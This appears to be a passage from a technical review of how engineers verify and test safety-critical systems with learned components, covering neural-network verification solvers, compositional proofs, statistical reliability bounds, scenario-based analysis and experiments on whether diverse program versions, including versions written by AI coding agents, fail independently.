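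The benchmarks include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the properties to be checked concern small changes to the pixels of particular images. The vision transformers, a newer type of network, have only two or three layers and classify about 60 per cent of images correctly. One benchmark for controllers is closer to what an engineer needs. It tests whether a neural controller and its Lyapunov function satisfy the stability conditions for a simulated drone.

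Solvers can give wrong answers. The organisers counted one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN, none from Vibecheck and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. These counts include answers that lacked a required counterexample. A false claim that a property holds is harder to catch. The organisers generally don't know the correct answer in advance, so they would notice the error only if another tool found a valid counterexample. Many solvers also assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs in rounded arithmetic, so a result very close to a limit may be wrong in operation.

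Solvers that verify neural networks could produce proofs for a separate program to check. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal. Elboher, Isac and colleagues address one obstacle in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)*. Solvers increasingly replace a large network with a simpler approximation, but existing proof-producing solvers did not support that step. The researchers propose proving separately that the simpler network has the property being verified and that the approximation is valid.

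### Splitting one large network

These solvers often run out of memory before they run out of time. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with CoVeNN, a program that cuts a network into consecutive parts and verifies one part at a time. It proves ranges for the numbers each part passes on, then assumes those ranges when it verifies the next part. Signals travel only forwards through the network, so this method avoids the circular dependence that can undermine contracts between cars.

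The difficulty is finding ranges wide enough to be true and narrow enough to prove the final property. In the paper's example, the first part passes on two numbers, and a quick calculation gives ranges of −5 to 5 and −10 to 10, which are too wide for the proof. In samples of the network's actual behaviour, the two numbers stay between −2 and 2 and between −4 and 4. CoVeNN therefore tries intermediate ranges of −3 to 3 and −5 to 5. When the solver cannot prove those, CoVeNN widens them by the shortfall the solver reports, to −4 to 4 and −7 to 7. These ranges are certain to hold and are narrow enough to complete the proof.

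The researchers tested seven networks on 140 properties, each stating that a small change to an input has little or no effect on the output. They allowed an hour and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory for each problem.

| Method | Properties verified |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN alone | 11 |
| NeuralSAT alone | 14 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT, without narrowing the ranges | 45 |
| CoVeNN with α,β-CROWN | 59 |
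| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | 95 |

Forty-two of the problems were not solved by any method. CoVeNN split the deepest network, which had 110 layers, into three parts and verified 13 of its 20 properties. The comparison may be unfair to α,β-CROWN, because the researchers did not tune it as its developers would and it did not fully support one type of layer in some of the networks. CoVeNN also inherits any errors in the solver it uses.

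These results show that composition can let a solver prove more than it otherwise could. However, the composed whole is still a single network, and proving that its output is stable under small changes to an image does not establish that it interprets the image correctly.

### When the input is a camera image

The crosswind property can be written as inequalities on the network's inputs because those inputs are distances. If the controller used a camera, ψ would have to begin with a condition like "for every image of a road on which the car is 2 metres from the centre", and nobody can write that as a set of inequalities on pixels.

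In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues from NASA Ames, Carnegie Mellon and Boeing studied an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. A conventional controller then chooses to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

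The researchers remove the camera and the network from the model and let the estimates take any value. A program then does the following:

1. It combines the controller and the aircraft's movements into a model with a finite number of states, some of which are unsafe.
2. It works backwards from the unsafe states to find every sequence of estimates that could lead to one.
3. It forbids those sequences and allows all others.

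The result is the weakest assumption that guarantees safety. In the model, a perception system keeps the aircraft safe if and only if it meets this assumption.

The assumption tolerates many errors. In the simplest version, the model divides both position and heading into left, middle and right, which gives nine possible estimates. If the aircraft is on the right and heading right, it has to turn left. Three of the nine estimates produce that command, so TaxiNet may report that the aircraft is in the middle and heading right, or on the right and heading straight, without causing harm. The assumption is also compact, with 301 states when the program divided the position into 101 bands, compared with 92,709 in the model of the controller and aircraft.

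The system-level theorem holds only if TaxiNet meets the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues do not prove that it does, because they consider the network too complex and the camera and lighting too hard to model. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) shows that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark surroundings, which is why the condition matters.

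The assumption can still serve as a monitor during operation. Since the monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, it has to use a stricter form of the assumption that refers only to the estimates. The researchers used TaxiNet's error rates on 11,108 images to calculate how often this stricter form would be violated. For both a more accurate and a less accurate version of the network, the probability of at least one violation approached 1 as the run grew longer. Some other system has to be ready to take over when a violation occurs, even though the aircraft may still be on the taxiway.

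### Several learned controllers

Each two-part proof above covers one learned controller. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) comes closer to a network of controllers by considering a car with a neural controller and one other car in the same lane. The other car may accelerate or brake in any way within fixed physical limits and may react at any moment. The controlled car reacts at least once every T seconds, and its braking strength may vary within known limits.

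A proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software with continuous motion, shows that a certain range of control actions prevents a collision for all time. The inequalities that a network must satisfy are derived from that proof. In the simplest illustration, a car must keep its position p positive, and its controller picks a velocity v at least every T seconds. The inequality is p + Tv > 0.

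Their proof makes no assumption about how the other car chooses its actions, so that car could have a learned controller too. If every follower in a convoy had such a proof relative to the car ahead, an engineer might link the proofs by induction over time steps, as with the braking contracts, though Prebet and colleagues do not do this. The resulting guarantee would be cautious, because each car would have to leave enough room for the worst the car ahead could do, even if both controllers had learned to cooperate. The string-stability certificates that Zhou and colleagues trained cover several interacting learned controllers together, but not controllers that were trained without a certificate.

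Prebet and colleagues checked two networks trained in the simulator supplied for their case study and found many situations in which the networks acted unsafely. They also found that the simulator did not match the written specification, so the networks had learned to drive in a different model of the road from the one in which the proof required them to be safe. The researchers tried to correct the differences.

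## Simulation and testing: combining statistical evidence

When a learned controller is too complex for proof, engineers run it many times, in simulation or on the road, and count the failures.

### What failure-free tests establish

Suppose that every trial fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. If n trials produce no failure, then either p is below about 3/n or an event with a chance of less than one in 20 has occurred. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on p. A single failure in the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

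The trials have to be independent, and engineers can easily overcount them. A controller that acts ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions in an hour, but consecutive decisions have almost the same inputs, so an hour of driving provides far fewer than 36,000 independent trials. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, accept that a driving monitor's successive decisions are at best approximately independent. They also show that if a log lists a monitor's failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers, it can support a dangerously optimistic claim even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

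### One failure in a billion hours

A common target for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a critical system with that failure rate would have about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours without a failure. Running day and night, one vehicle would need about 342,000 years to accumulate those hours, and 1,000 vehicles would need 342 years.

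Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing alone cannot show that a system meets such targets. Their example is ten times stricter, allowing a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies of the system at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

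Extrapolating from the progress of debugging does not help. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1 per cent after its sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to these figures and found that the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but that finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem either. If three versions each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, two of them fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. But if a shared weakness makes two of them fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, and an engineer who assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

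Butler and Finelli also dismissed accelerated testing for controllers that act many times a second. Cheap parallel computing has weakened that part of their argument. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that the driverless-car company Waymo had already simulated more than 10 billion miles. At 30 miles per hour, that is about 330 million hours, a ninth of the three billion hours. The harder problem is now the simulator's accuracy. If the simulator omits a hazard that causes a failure once in a million hours on the road, no amount of simulation will reveal that failure.

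### Using what engineers already know

Engineers usually have some evidence about a system before they test it. Bayesian methods represent this evidence as a prior, a probability distribution over failure rates, and update it with the test results. If the tests produce no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which nobody can justify in detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor therefore makes only one or two statements they can defend, and uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

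Zhao and colleagues apply this to the claim that a driverless car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who caused about 1.09 per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. Suppose that the developer aimed for a rate 100 times lower and the assessor is 90 per cent confident of success. In the least favourable case, the remaining 10 per cent of probability lies just above the human rate, where tests have most difficulty exposing it. The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1 and need to reach 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence. Over n miles without a death, they grow by a factor of about

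e^((p − ε)n),

where p is the human rate and ε the developer's target. The required factor is 19/9, which takes 69 million miles. The 3/n rule would demand 275 million. An assessor who started with only 10 per cent confidence would need 476 million.

This reduction in testing is useful, but too small to make the aircraft target practical to demonstrate. An assessor who was 90 per cent confident that a system failed at most once in 100 billion hours would still need about 750 million failure-free hours to claim one failure per billion hours. The assessor would also have to justify the 90 per cent confidence, using evidence such as simulation, the record of similar systems or formal verification of a simple safety subsystem. Littlewood and Strigini likewise concluded that combining different kinds of evidence raises the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not by enough.

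### A simple channel beside a complex one

Another reply relies on the system's architecture. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel A, which presumably contains faults, and a channel B so simple that it may contain none. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. Multiplying their two failure probabilities would be wrong, because a demand that is hard for A may also be hard for B. The assessor instead multiplies A's failure probability by the probability that B is imperfect:

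P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

This works because B's perfection is a property of its design and does not vary from one demand to the next. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. If B is imperfect, the bound covers the worst case, in which B fails whenever A does. For example, if A fails once in 10,000 demands and the chance that B is imperfect is one in 1,000, the bound is one in 10 million. Engineers could test A enough to support the first figure, while the second would come from analysis of B.

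The assessor's uncertainty about the two figures can still be linked. Suppose that, with equal probability, both are either 1.9 times as large as estimated or a tenth as large. Their averages are unchanged, but the average of their product is 1.8 times the original bound. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* reports methods that partly overcome this problem but give more conservative results. It also replaces perfection with a failure probability so small that a whole fleet would be unlikely to have even one failure.

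A learned driving controller can be channel A but is a poor candidate for channel B. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that protection software may be free of faults, but that this is not a realistic expectation for driving software built on machine learning. The argument therefore needs a simple function for channel B, such as braking to a stop, that is enough to keep the vehicle safe.

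### Testing only what remains uncertain

Vin and colleagues applied ScenicProver to a simulated emergency braking system that must keep a car more than 5 metres behind the one in front. Radar, laser and camera sensors each estimate the distance, and the system uses the middle estimate. A safety filter brakes fully when that estimate is too small.

The evidence for each contract came from a different source:

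| Contract | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Radar is accurate to 0.1 m if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide | Assumed supplier guarantee |
| Laser is accurate to 0.1 m without rain or snow | Assumed supplier guarantee |
| The distance filter outputs the middle value | Proof in Lean, a theorem prover |
| The combined distance is accurate when both supplier guarantees apply | Deduction from the three contracts above |
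| The combined distance is accurate in all other conditions | Simulation |
| The speedometer is accurate | Assumption |
| The safety filter brakes fully when the measured distance is too small | Proof in Lean |
| Full braking slows the car by a stated amount, with probability at least 0.99 | Assumed result of outside tests |

The deduction in the fourth row holds whatever the camera measures, because if radar and laser are both within 0.1 metres of the true distance, the middle value must be too. For each random scene, ScenicProver checked the weather and the width of the car in front to see whether the radar and laser guarantees both applied. They did in about 35 per cent of cases, and it recorded a pass for these without running the simulation. All the simulations it ran were therefore of the other 65 per cent.

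Vin and colleagues compared this with a "naïve" method, which they describe as testing the system as a whole, though their appendix shows that it also used the same proofs about the filter and the same assumptions about speed and braking. It differed in testing the combined distance estimate in all conditions. Each method ran for 480 minutes.

| | Naïve method | With supplier guarantees |
|---|---|---|
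| Completed simulations | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Failures in simulation | 220 | 197 |
| Passes recorded without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
| Success rate of the distance estimate | 0.9388 | 0.9643 |
| Lower bound for the distance estimate | 0.9255 | 0.9559 |
| Lower bound for the whole system | 0.9155 | 0.9459 |

The last row follows from the union bound, with 0.99 for the brakes. For example, 0.9559 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.9459. A proof in Lean shows that an accurate distance, a correct speed, a working filter and effective brakes together keep the gap above 5 metres. With the supplier guarantees, the bound for the whole system reached 0.9327 after 15 minutes, higher than the naïve method achieved in eight hours.

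Most of the improvement came from counting the guaranteed cases as certain successes. This raised the success rate of the distance estimate by 2.55 percentage points, while the larger number of cases narrowed the statistical margin by only about 0.5 points. More testing would add little, because at the observed failure rate the bound for the whole system could never exceed about 0.954.

The failure counts also contain an unexplained discrepancy. The simulations outside the guaranteed conditions failed 5.4 per cent of the time. If the guaranteed cases never failed, about 3.5 per cent of the naïve method's runs should have failed, but 6.1 per cent did. That gap is much too large to be chance. The simulated sensors may sometimes have broken their guarantees, in which case the higher bound would not be justified for the simulated system.

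### How much the assumptions matter

ScenicProver assumes that its pieces of evidence are independent, so it multiplies their confidence levels. Two results at 99.9 per cent confidence give 99.8 per cent for the pair. The assumption hardly matters here, because adding the two 0.1 per cent chances of error gives almost the same answer without it. It would matter more with many results at lower confidence. Ten results at 95 per cent give 60 per cent if they are independent, but only 50 per cent is guaranteed if they are not.

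The supplier guarantees matter much more, because the calculation treats them as certain. If the distance estimate were wrong in 5 per cent of the cases the guarantees cover, the bound would have to fall by about 1.75 percentage points, more than half of the total gain. An engineer could assign each guarantee a probability below 1, but would need evidence from the supplier to choose that probability.

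The bound also applies only to the simulator. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. Their sensors are short formulas that add errors to the true distance, and even the "camera" contains no neural network. The case study therefore shows how to combine evidence about a system with a learned component, but it doesn't test a real one. The 35 per cent figure depends on how often the simulator generates rain, snow and narrow vehicles, so the guarantees would cover fewer cases for a car in a wetter climate.

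### Dividing a journey into scenarios

ScenicProver divides a system mainly by component. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025 Symposium on AI Verification) divides a long task by time into scenarios. Each scenario is a fixed number of steps under one condition, such as bright or dark surroundings.

For each condition, the researchers run the perception network on test images and count how often each true position produces each estimate. They combine these frequencies with the controller and a model of the vehicle's movement. For every starting state, a program then calculates the probability of an error during the scenario and the probability of each possible end state.

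Suppose an aircraft that starts a scenario off-centre has a 0.2 chance of leaving the taxiway, a 0.6 chance of ending off-centre and a 0.2 chance of ending near the centre. If it starts near the centre, its chance of leaving is 0.1. Over two such scenarios, an aircraft that starts off-centre leaves the taxiway with probability

0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

The same calculation joins scenarios of any kind, in any order. The researchers applied it to TaxiNet, which estimated the aircraft's heading correctly for 91 per cent of bright images and 54 per cent of dark ones. They assumed at least a 90 per cent chance that the aircraft started on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. Each scenario lasted 20 steps.

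| Conditions | Worst-case probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| All images pooled, for both scenarios | 0.307 |

Pooling the images overstated the risk in continuous bright light tenfold and understated it in continuous darkness by almost half. The order of the lighting conditions also mattered, because an aircraft that was badly placed when it left the dark could still fail in good light.

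The second case study was a simulated small race car with a laser scanner. With a similarly good start, its worst-case error probability was 0 on four straight segments, 0.069 on four right turns and 0.338 on four left turns, but 0.514 on a track made of a right turn, two straights and a left turn. A low failure rate on each type of segment would therefore not show that the car is safe on a mixed track, because one segment can leave it badly placed for the next.

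If the order of scenarios is unknown, the researchers look for a suitable set of starting distributions. From any distribution in the set, every scenario must have an error probability of at most ε and, if no error occurs, must end with a distribution in the same set. The error probability over k scenarios is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For TaxiNet in bright surroundings, they proved this with ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of 63 per cent over 100 scenarios. For any mixture of bright and dark surroundings, ε was 0.306, so the bound reaches 84 per cent after five scenarios. These bounds can be much higher than the true risk.

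The method treats each estimate as a random draw that depends only on the current state and condition. But real camera errors may persist, because successive images look alike. If the network misreads one image in ten, and errors are independent, it will misread all three images in one set of three in 1,000. If every misreading lasted for three images, it could misread all three in as many as one set in ten. This difference matters if three misreadings in a row cause an accident. The measured frequencies are also only estimates. In a related analysis of TaxiNet, Pasareanu's *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* calculates confidence intervals for the system's safety, but these still depend on whether the test images represent the conditions the aircraft will meet.

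### Retraining a component

When engineers retrain one component, contracts show which evidence they must replace:

| Change | Evidence to repeat | Evidence that remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| New camera network in the braking system | Simulations outside the supplier guarantees | Proofs about the filters, supplier guarantees, braking tests |
| New TaxiNet network | Error frequencies in every condition, then the scenario calculations | Models of the controller and the aircraft |
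| New controller for the taxiing aircraft | Scenario calculations | Error frequencies, if images from each position remain similar |
| New learned driving controller behind the braking filter | Simulations in which the car's driving affects what the sensors see | Proof that the filter brakes when the measured distance is too small |

Computing the TaxiNet results for both lighting conditions took about 80 seconds, so the calculations are quick to repeat. But engineers should not keep choosing new networks by their scores on the same images, because the scores would gradually become too optimistic.

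Evidence from driving the complete vehicle is harder to reuse. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough for the claim in their earlier example. The developer then replaces its software, possibly with a retrained network. The further miles needed depend on the assessor's confidence, before testing the new version, that it is no worse than the old one:

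| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

If the assessor is 80 per cent confident that the update did not make the car worse, the new version needs more testing than the old one did. The old version's miles are no evidence against the remaining 20 per cent chance, and the assessor has no separate prior confidence that the new version meets the developer's target. Littlewood and Strigini explain why it is hard to justify confidence that a change has not made a system worse. A repair can introduce a new fault that makes the system less reliable by any amount, and they see no way to rule this out except long operation without failure. Retraining raises the same difficulty, since it can alter a network's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the fault that prompted it.

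Reusing old evidence is easier to justify when only the surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticise the common practice of accepting or discarding all earlier evidence. In their example, the share of difficult situations falls from 14 to 9 per cent when a car moves from winter to summer driving. Given 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter situations can replace about 120 summer ones. They leave software changes to future work.

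In a convoy, retraining car 2 changes the conditions in which car 3 drives. Car 3's earlier tests keep some of their value if an assessor can justify believing that the new car 2 is no harder to follow. If all four followers receive the update, both car 3's controller and the car in front of it differ from the ones tested.

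## Experiments on whether diverse versions fail independently

Since Eckhardt and Lee's model cannot predict how often separately developed versions will fail together, researchers have to measure it.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at two American universities to each write the same program, which reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs, and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from that of a heavily tested reference program.

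Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs. To test independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more programs should fail on the same input by chance. The probability is

1 − P₀ − P₁,

where P₀ is the probability that no program fails and P₁ the probability that exactly one does, both calculated from the programs' individual failure rates. This predicts about 126 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher, so they rejected independence.

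Programs written in different states still failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, the students had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor understanding of geometry, not to the specification.

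### The dispute over N-version design

The main critics were Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped to invent N-version design, and his former students. They argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were at least as reliable as those in the critics' own experiments. They also pointed out that the critics had counted identical faults instead of testing whether failures coincided. In Knight and Leveson's programs, faults that seemed unrelated often caused failures on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs developed by a process close to the one the critics recommended. This group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

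A stronger objection is that a vote produces a wrong answer only if the failing versions agree on it. If they give different wrong answers, the system detects a problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed, since otherwise any program could be made perfectly reliable by always aborting. Who is right depends on whether the system has a safe default. Their 1986 paper describes a Swedish railway system that turns its signals red when two programs disagree, which is safe because trains can stop, but an aircraft's flight controller has no such default.

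In 1997, Les Hatton accepted that versions fail together but argued that three ordinary versions can still be more reliable than one excellent version that costs as much. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, examined this argument using the original data. An average program failed on 698 inputs in a million and an average three-version vote on 37, a 19-fold improvement. The improvement would have been more than 600-fold if failures were independent, but Hatton's argument still holds if spending the same money on a single program could not make it 19 times as reliable.

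Hatton also expected the advantage to grow as the versions improved. Littlewood and colleagues found mixed evidence. Removing the four least reliable programs from Knight and Leveson's data reduced the improvement to 7-fold, but removing the 15 least reliable raised it to 92-fold. In the NASA data, the improvement ranged from 2-fold to 64-fold across six operating conditions and was smallest where the programs were most reliable. They concluded that nobody can assume in advance that diversity is the better investment.

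### Coding agents repeat the experiment

AI coding agents, which use a language model to write and run code, have made extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to 23 combinations of agent and model. Each combination wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 configurations. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

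| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, expected by chance | About 126 | 115.36 |
| Most programs failing on one input | 8 | 18 |
| Mean failures, one program | 698 | 387.44 |
| Mean failures, vote of three | 37 | 130.99 |
| The same, if failures were independent | About 1.1 | About 0.3 |

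The agents' programs failed less often on average than the students', but voting improved them only threefold. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different reference programs and test generators. The published totals imply that 18 of the 21 faulty programs all failed on the same 419 inputs.

Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

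Changing the agent made little difference. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 87 out of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 out of 52 pairs from the same agent. Changing the programming language did not remove the shared failures either. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explains a smaller group of failures, which arose because the specification didn't say how to compare angles close to a limit. But the specification had no such gap about whether three points fit inside a circle, so the main fault looks more like the students' trouble with geometry.

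### Why most of the triples never failed

Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs and report that 11,844 of the 17,296 triples never failed. They call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. However, a vote of three cannot fail if two of its members are flawless, and 27 of the programs never failed in the test. The number of triples with at least two flawless members is

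2,925 + 351 × 21 = 10,296,

where 2,925 is the number of ways to choose three flawless programs, 351 the number of ways to choose two, and 21 the number of faulty programs that could join them. Only the remaining 1,548 triples owe their perfect record to faulty programs failing on different inputs. Of the 7,000 triples with two or three faulty members, 78 per cent failed at least once.

The fall in mean failures also depends heavily on one program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for 56 per cent of all individual failures. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times and the average triple about 123 times, so voting would have reduced failures by a factor of only 1.4. Voting therefore protected well against one unusually bad program but poorly against the shared mistake.

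More testing might have worked better. A set of 200 random tests has only an 8 per cent chance of exposing a fault that affects 419 inputs in a million, while 10,000 tests would have a 98 per cent chance. Testing requires knowing the right answers, but cheap versions can help find them. No input caused more than 18 of the 48 programs to fail, so a majority vote of all 48 would have been right every time. Engineers could run many versions against one another before deployment, investigate the disagreements and install a single corrected program.

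### How much of the possible gain voting achieves

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, extended the question to 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve language models wrote solutions in five programming languages under three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, then measured

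redundancy effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single).

Here R_single is the average reliability of the members, R_vote is the reliability of their majority vote, and R_independent is the reliability the vote would have if the members failed independently. A value of 1 means voting improves reliability as much as it would if failures were independent, and 0 means it gives no improvement.

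| Versions in the vote | Effectiveness, three versions | Effectiveness, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different programming languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, and changing the prompt made little difference. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one version to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. But no combination beat the best single model. The most reliable pairing reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS, one of its members, reached 0.98 alone. Effectiveness compares a voting system with its average member, so a system can score well on this measure and still be less reliable than its best member.

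The calculation of R_independent treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the shortfall comes from difficult tests that many programs fail, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The shortfall still matters to an engineer, whose system will also meet difficult inputs.

Nogueira and colleagues also found that different failures can have the same cause. On one problem about the layout of a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions and ignored its layout. Knight and Leveson had seen unrelated faults cause failures on the same inputs. Engineers therefore cannot predict how well a vote will work just by comparing the faults in the code.

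Better models made more diverse mistakes by one measure and less diverse mistakes by another. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. These results are compatible because the 2025 figure counts only questions that both models get wrong. Two strong models may rarely be wrong together but usually give the same wrong answer when they are.

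### From generated code to running networks

The experiments with coding agents and contest problems concern code that AI wrote in advance. The finished program is ordinary software that can control a car without running a neural network. The results apply directly to the conventional code around a learned controller. If four suppliers ask four coding agents to write the same distance calculation, all four cars could contain the same mistake.

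The numerical results for code do not carry over to learned controllers, because a learned controller runs the network itself, and networks may share training images rather than a misunderstanding of geometry. The same comparisons are still useful, and they are easier to make for networks. Image classifiers commonly err on several per cent of inputs, so a few thousand labelled images can reveal shared failures.

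In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) trained three networks with different designs on the same traffic-sign images. The table gives the networks' results on about 6,315 test images. A dangerous error is one that could cause a serious accident, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80.

| System | Wrong answers | Dangerous errors |
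|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 368 | 45 |
| VGG16 | 166 | 20 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 118 | 17 |
| Majority vote | 134 | 17 |
| Weighted soft vote | 101 | 11 |

The majority vote again made more errors than the best network. If the networks had failed independently, two or more would have been wrong on only about 19 images. The redundancy effectiveness per image is 0.42, close to the figure for generated code, though the similarity may be a coincidence.

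The weighted soft vote adds up the probabilities that the networks assign to each sign, giving safer networks more weight. EfficientNetB0 had a weight of 0.573, so its choice would always win a weighted vote on final answers. When the vote uses probabilities, the other two networks can outweigh it if its confidence is low. Suppose it gives 55 per cent to a limit of 60 and 45 per cent to a limit of 80, while the others both give 90 per cent to 80. The total for 80 is 0.573 × 0.45 + 0.427 × 0.9 = 0.64, so 80 wins.

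The benefit was small, however. When Gao and colleagues divided the images differently, weighted soft voting reduced dangerous errors only from 16 to 14. When they altered the pixels slightly to mislead the networks, the best network made 118 dangerous errors, the weighted soft vote 48 and the majority vote 338. The majority vote probably did worse largely because it used the answer from AlexNet, the least accurate network, whenever all three disagreed. Slowing the car when the networks disagreed might have avoided many of these errors.

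### Errors that no vote can correct

Detecting objects is harder than classifying signs because one image may contain many objects. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) proposes two measures for this task and applies them to a simulated car. Coverage is the share of detections that at least one network gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. If two networks both detect a person, only one detects a bicycle and neither detects a dog, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. No voting rule can recover the dog, so coverage is an upper limit on the system's reliability. Reaching that limit is difficult because a rule that accepts every object reported by either network would find the bicycle but also accept every false alarm.

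Running the same model again adds little diversity. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take both images and text, on following paths through a picture. It measured how far two runs agreed about which images they got right, using

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

κ is about 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they fall on exactly the same images. Repeated runs of one model scored between 0.64 and 0.96. *LAION-C* (2025) found κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between vision models and people on a different task, classifying distorted images. This suggests that a human check fails more independently of a model than a second run does, although some images are difficult for both people and models.

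A different model can help even if its answer is not reliable enough to win a vote. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) asked models to select points on images and checked how often a second answer repeated the first one's error:

| Model | Same model repeats the error | Another model repeats the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 83% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 64% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.8 | 73% | 48% |

In one test that treated disagreement as an alarm, GPT-6.1 caught 4 of its own 23 errors, while another model caught 14 of them. The test did not involve driving, and a car would need a safe response to every alarm, including false ones.

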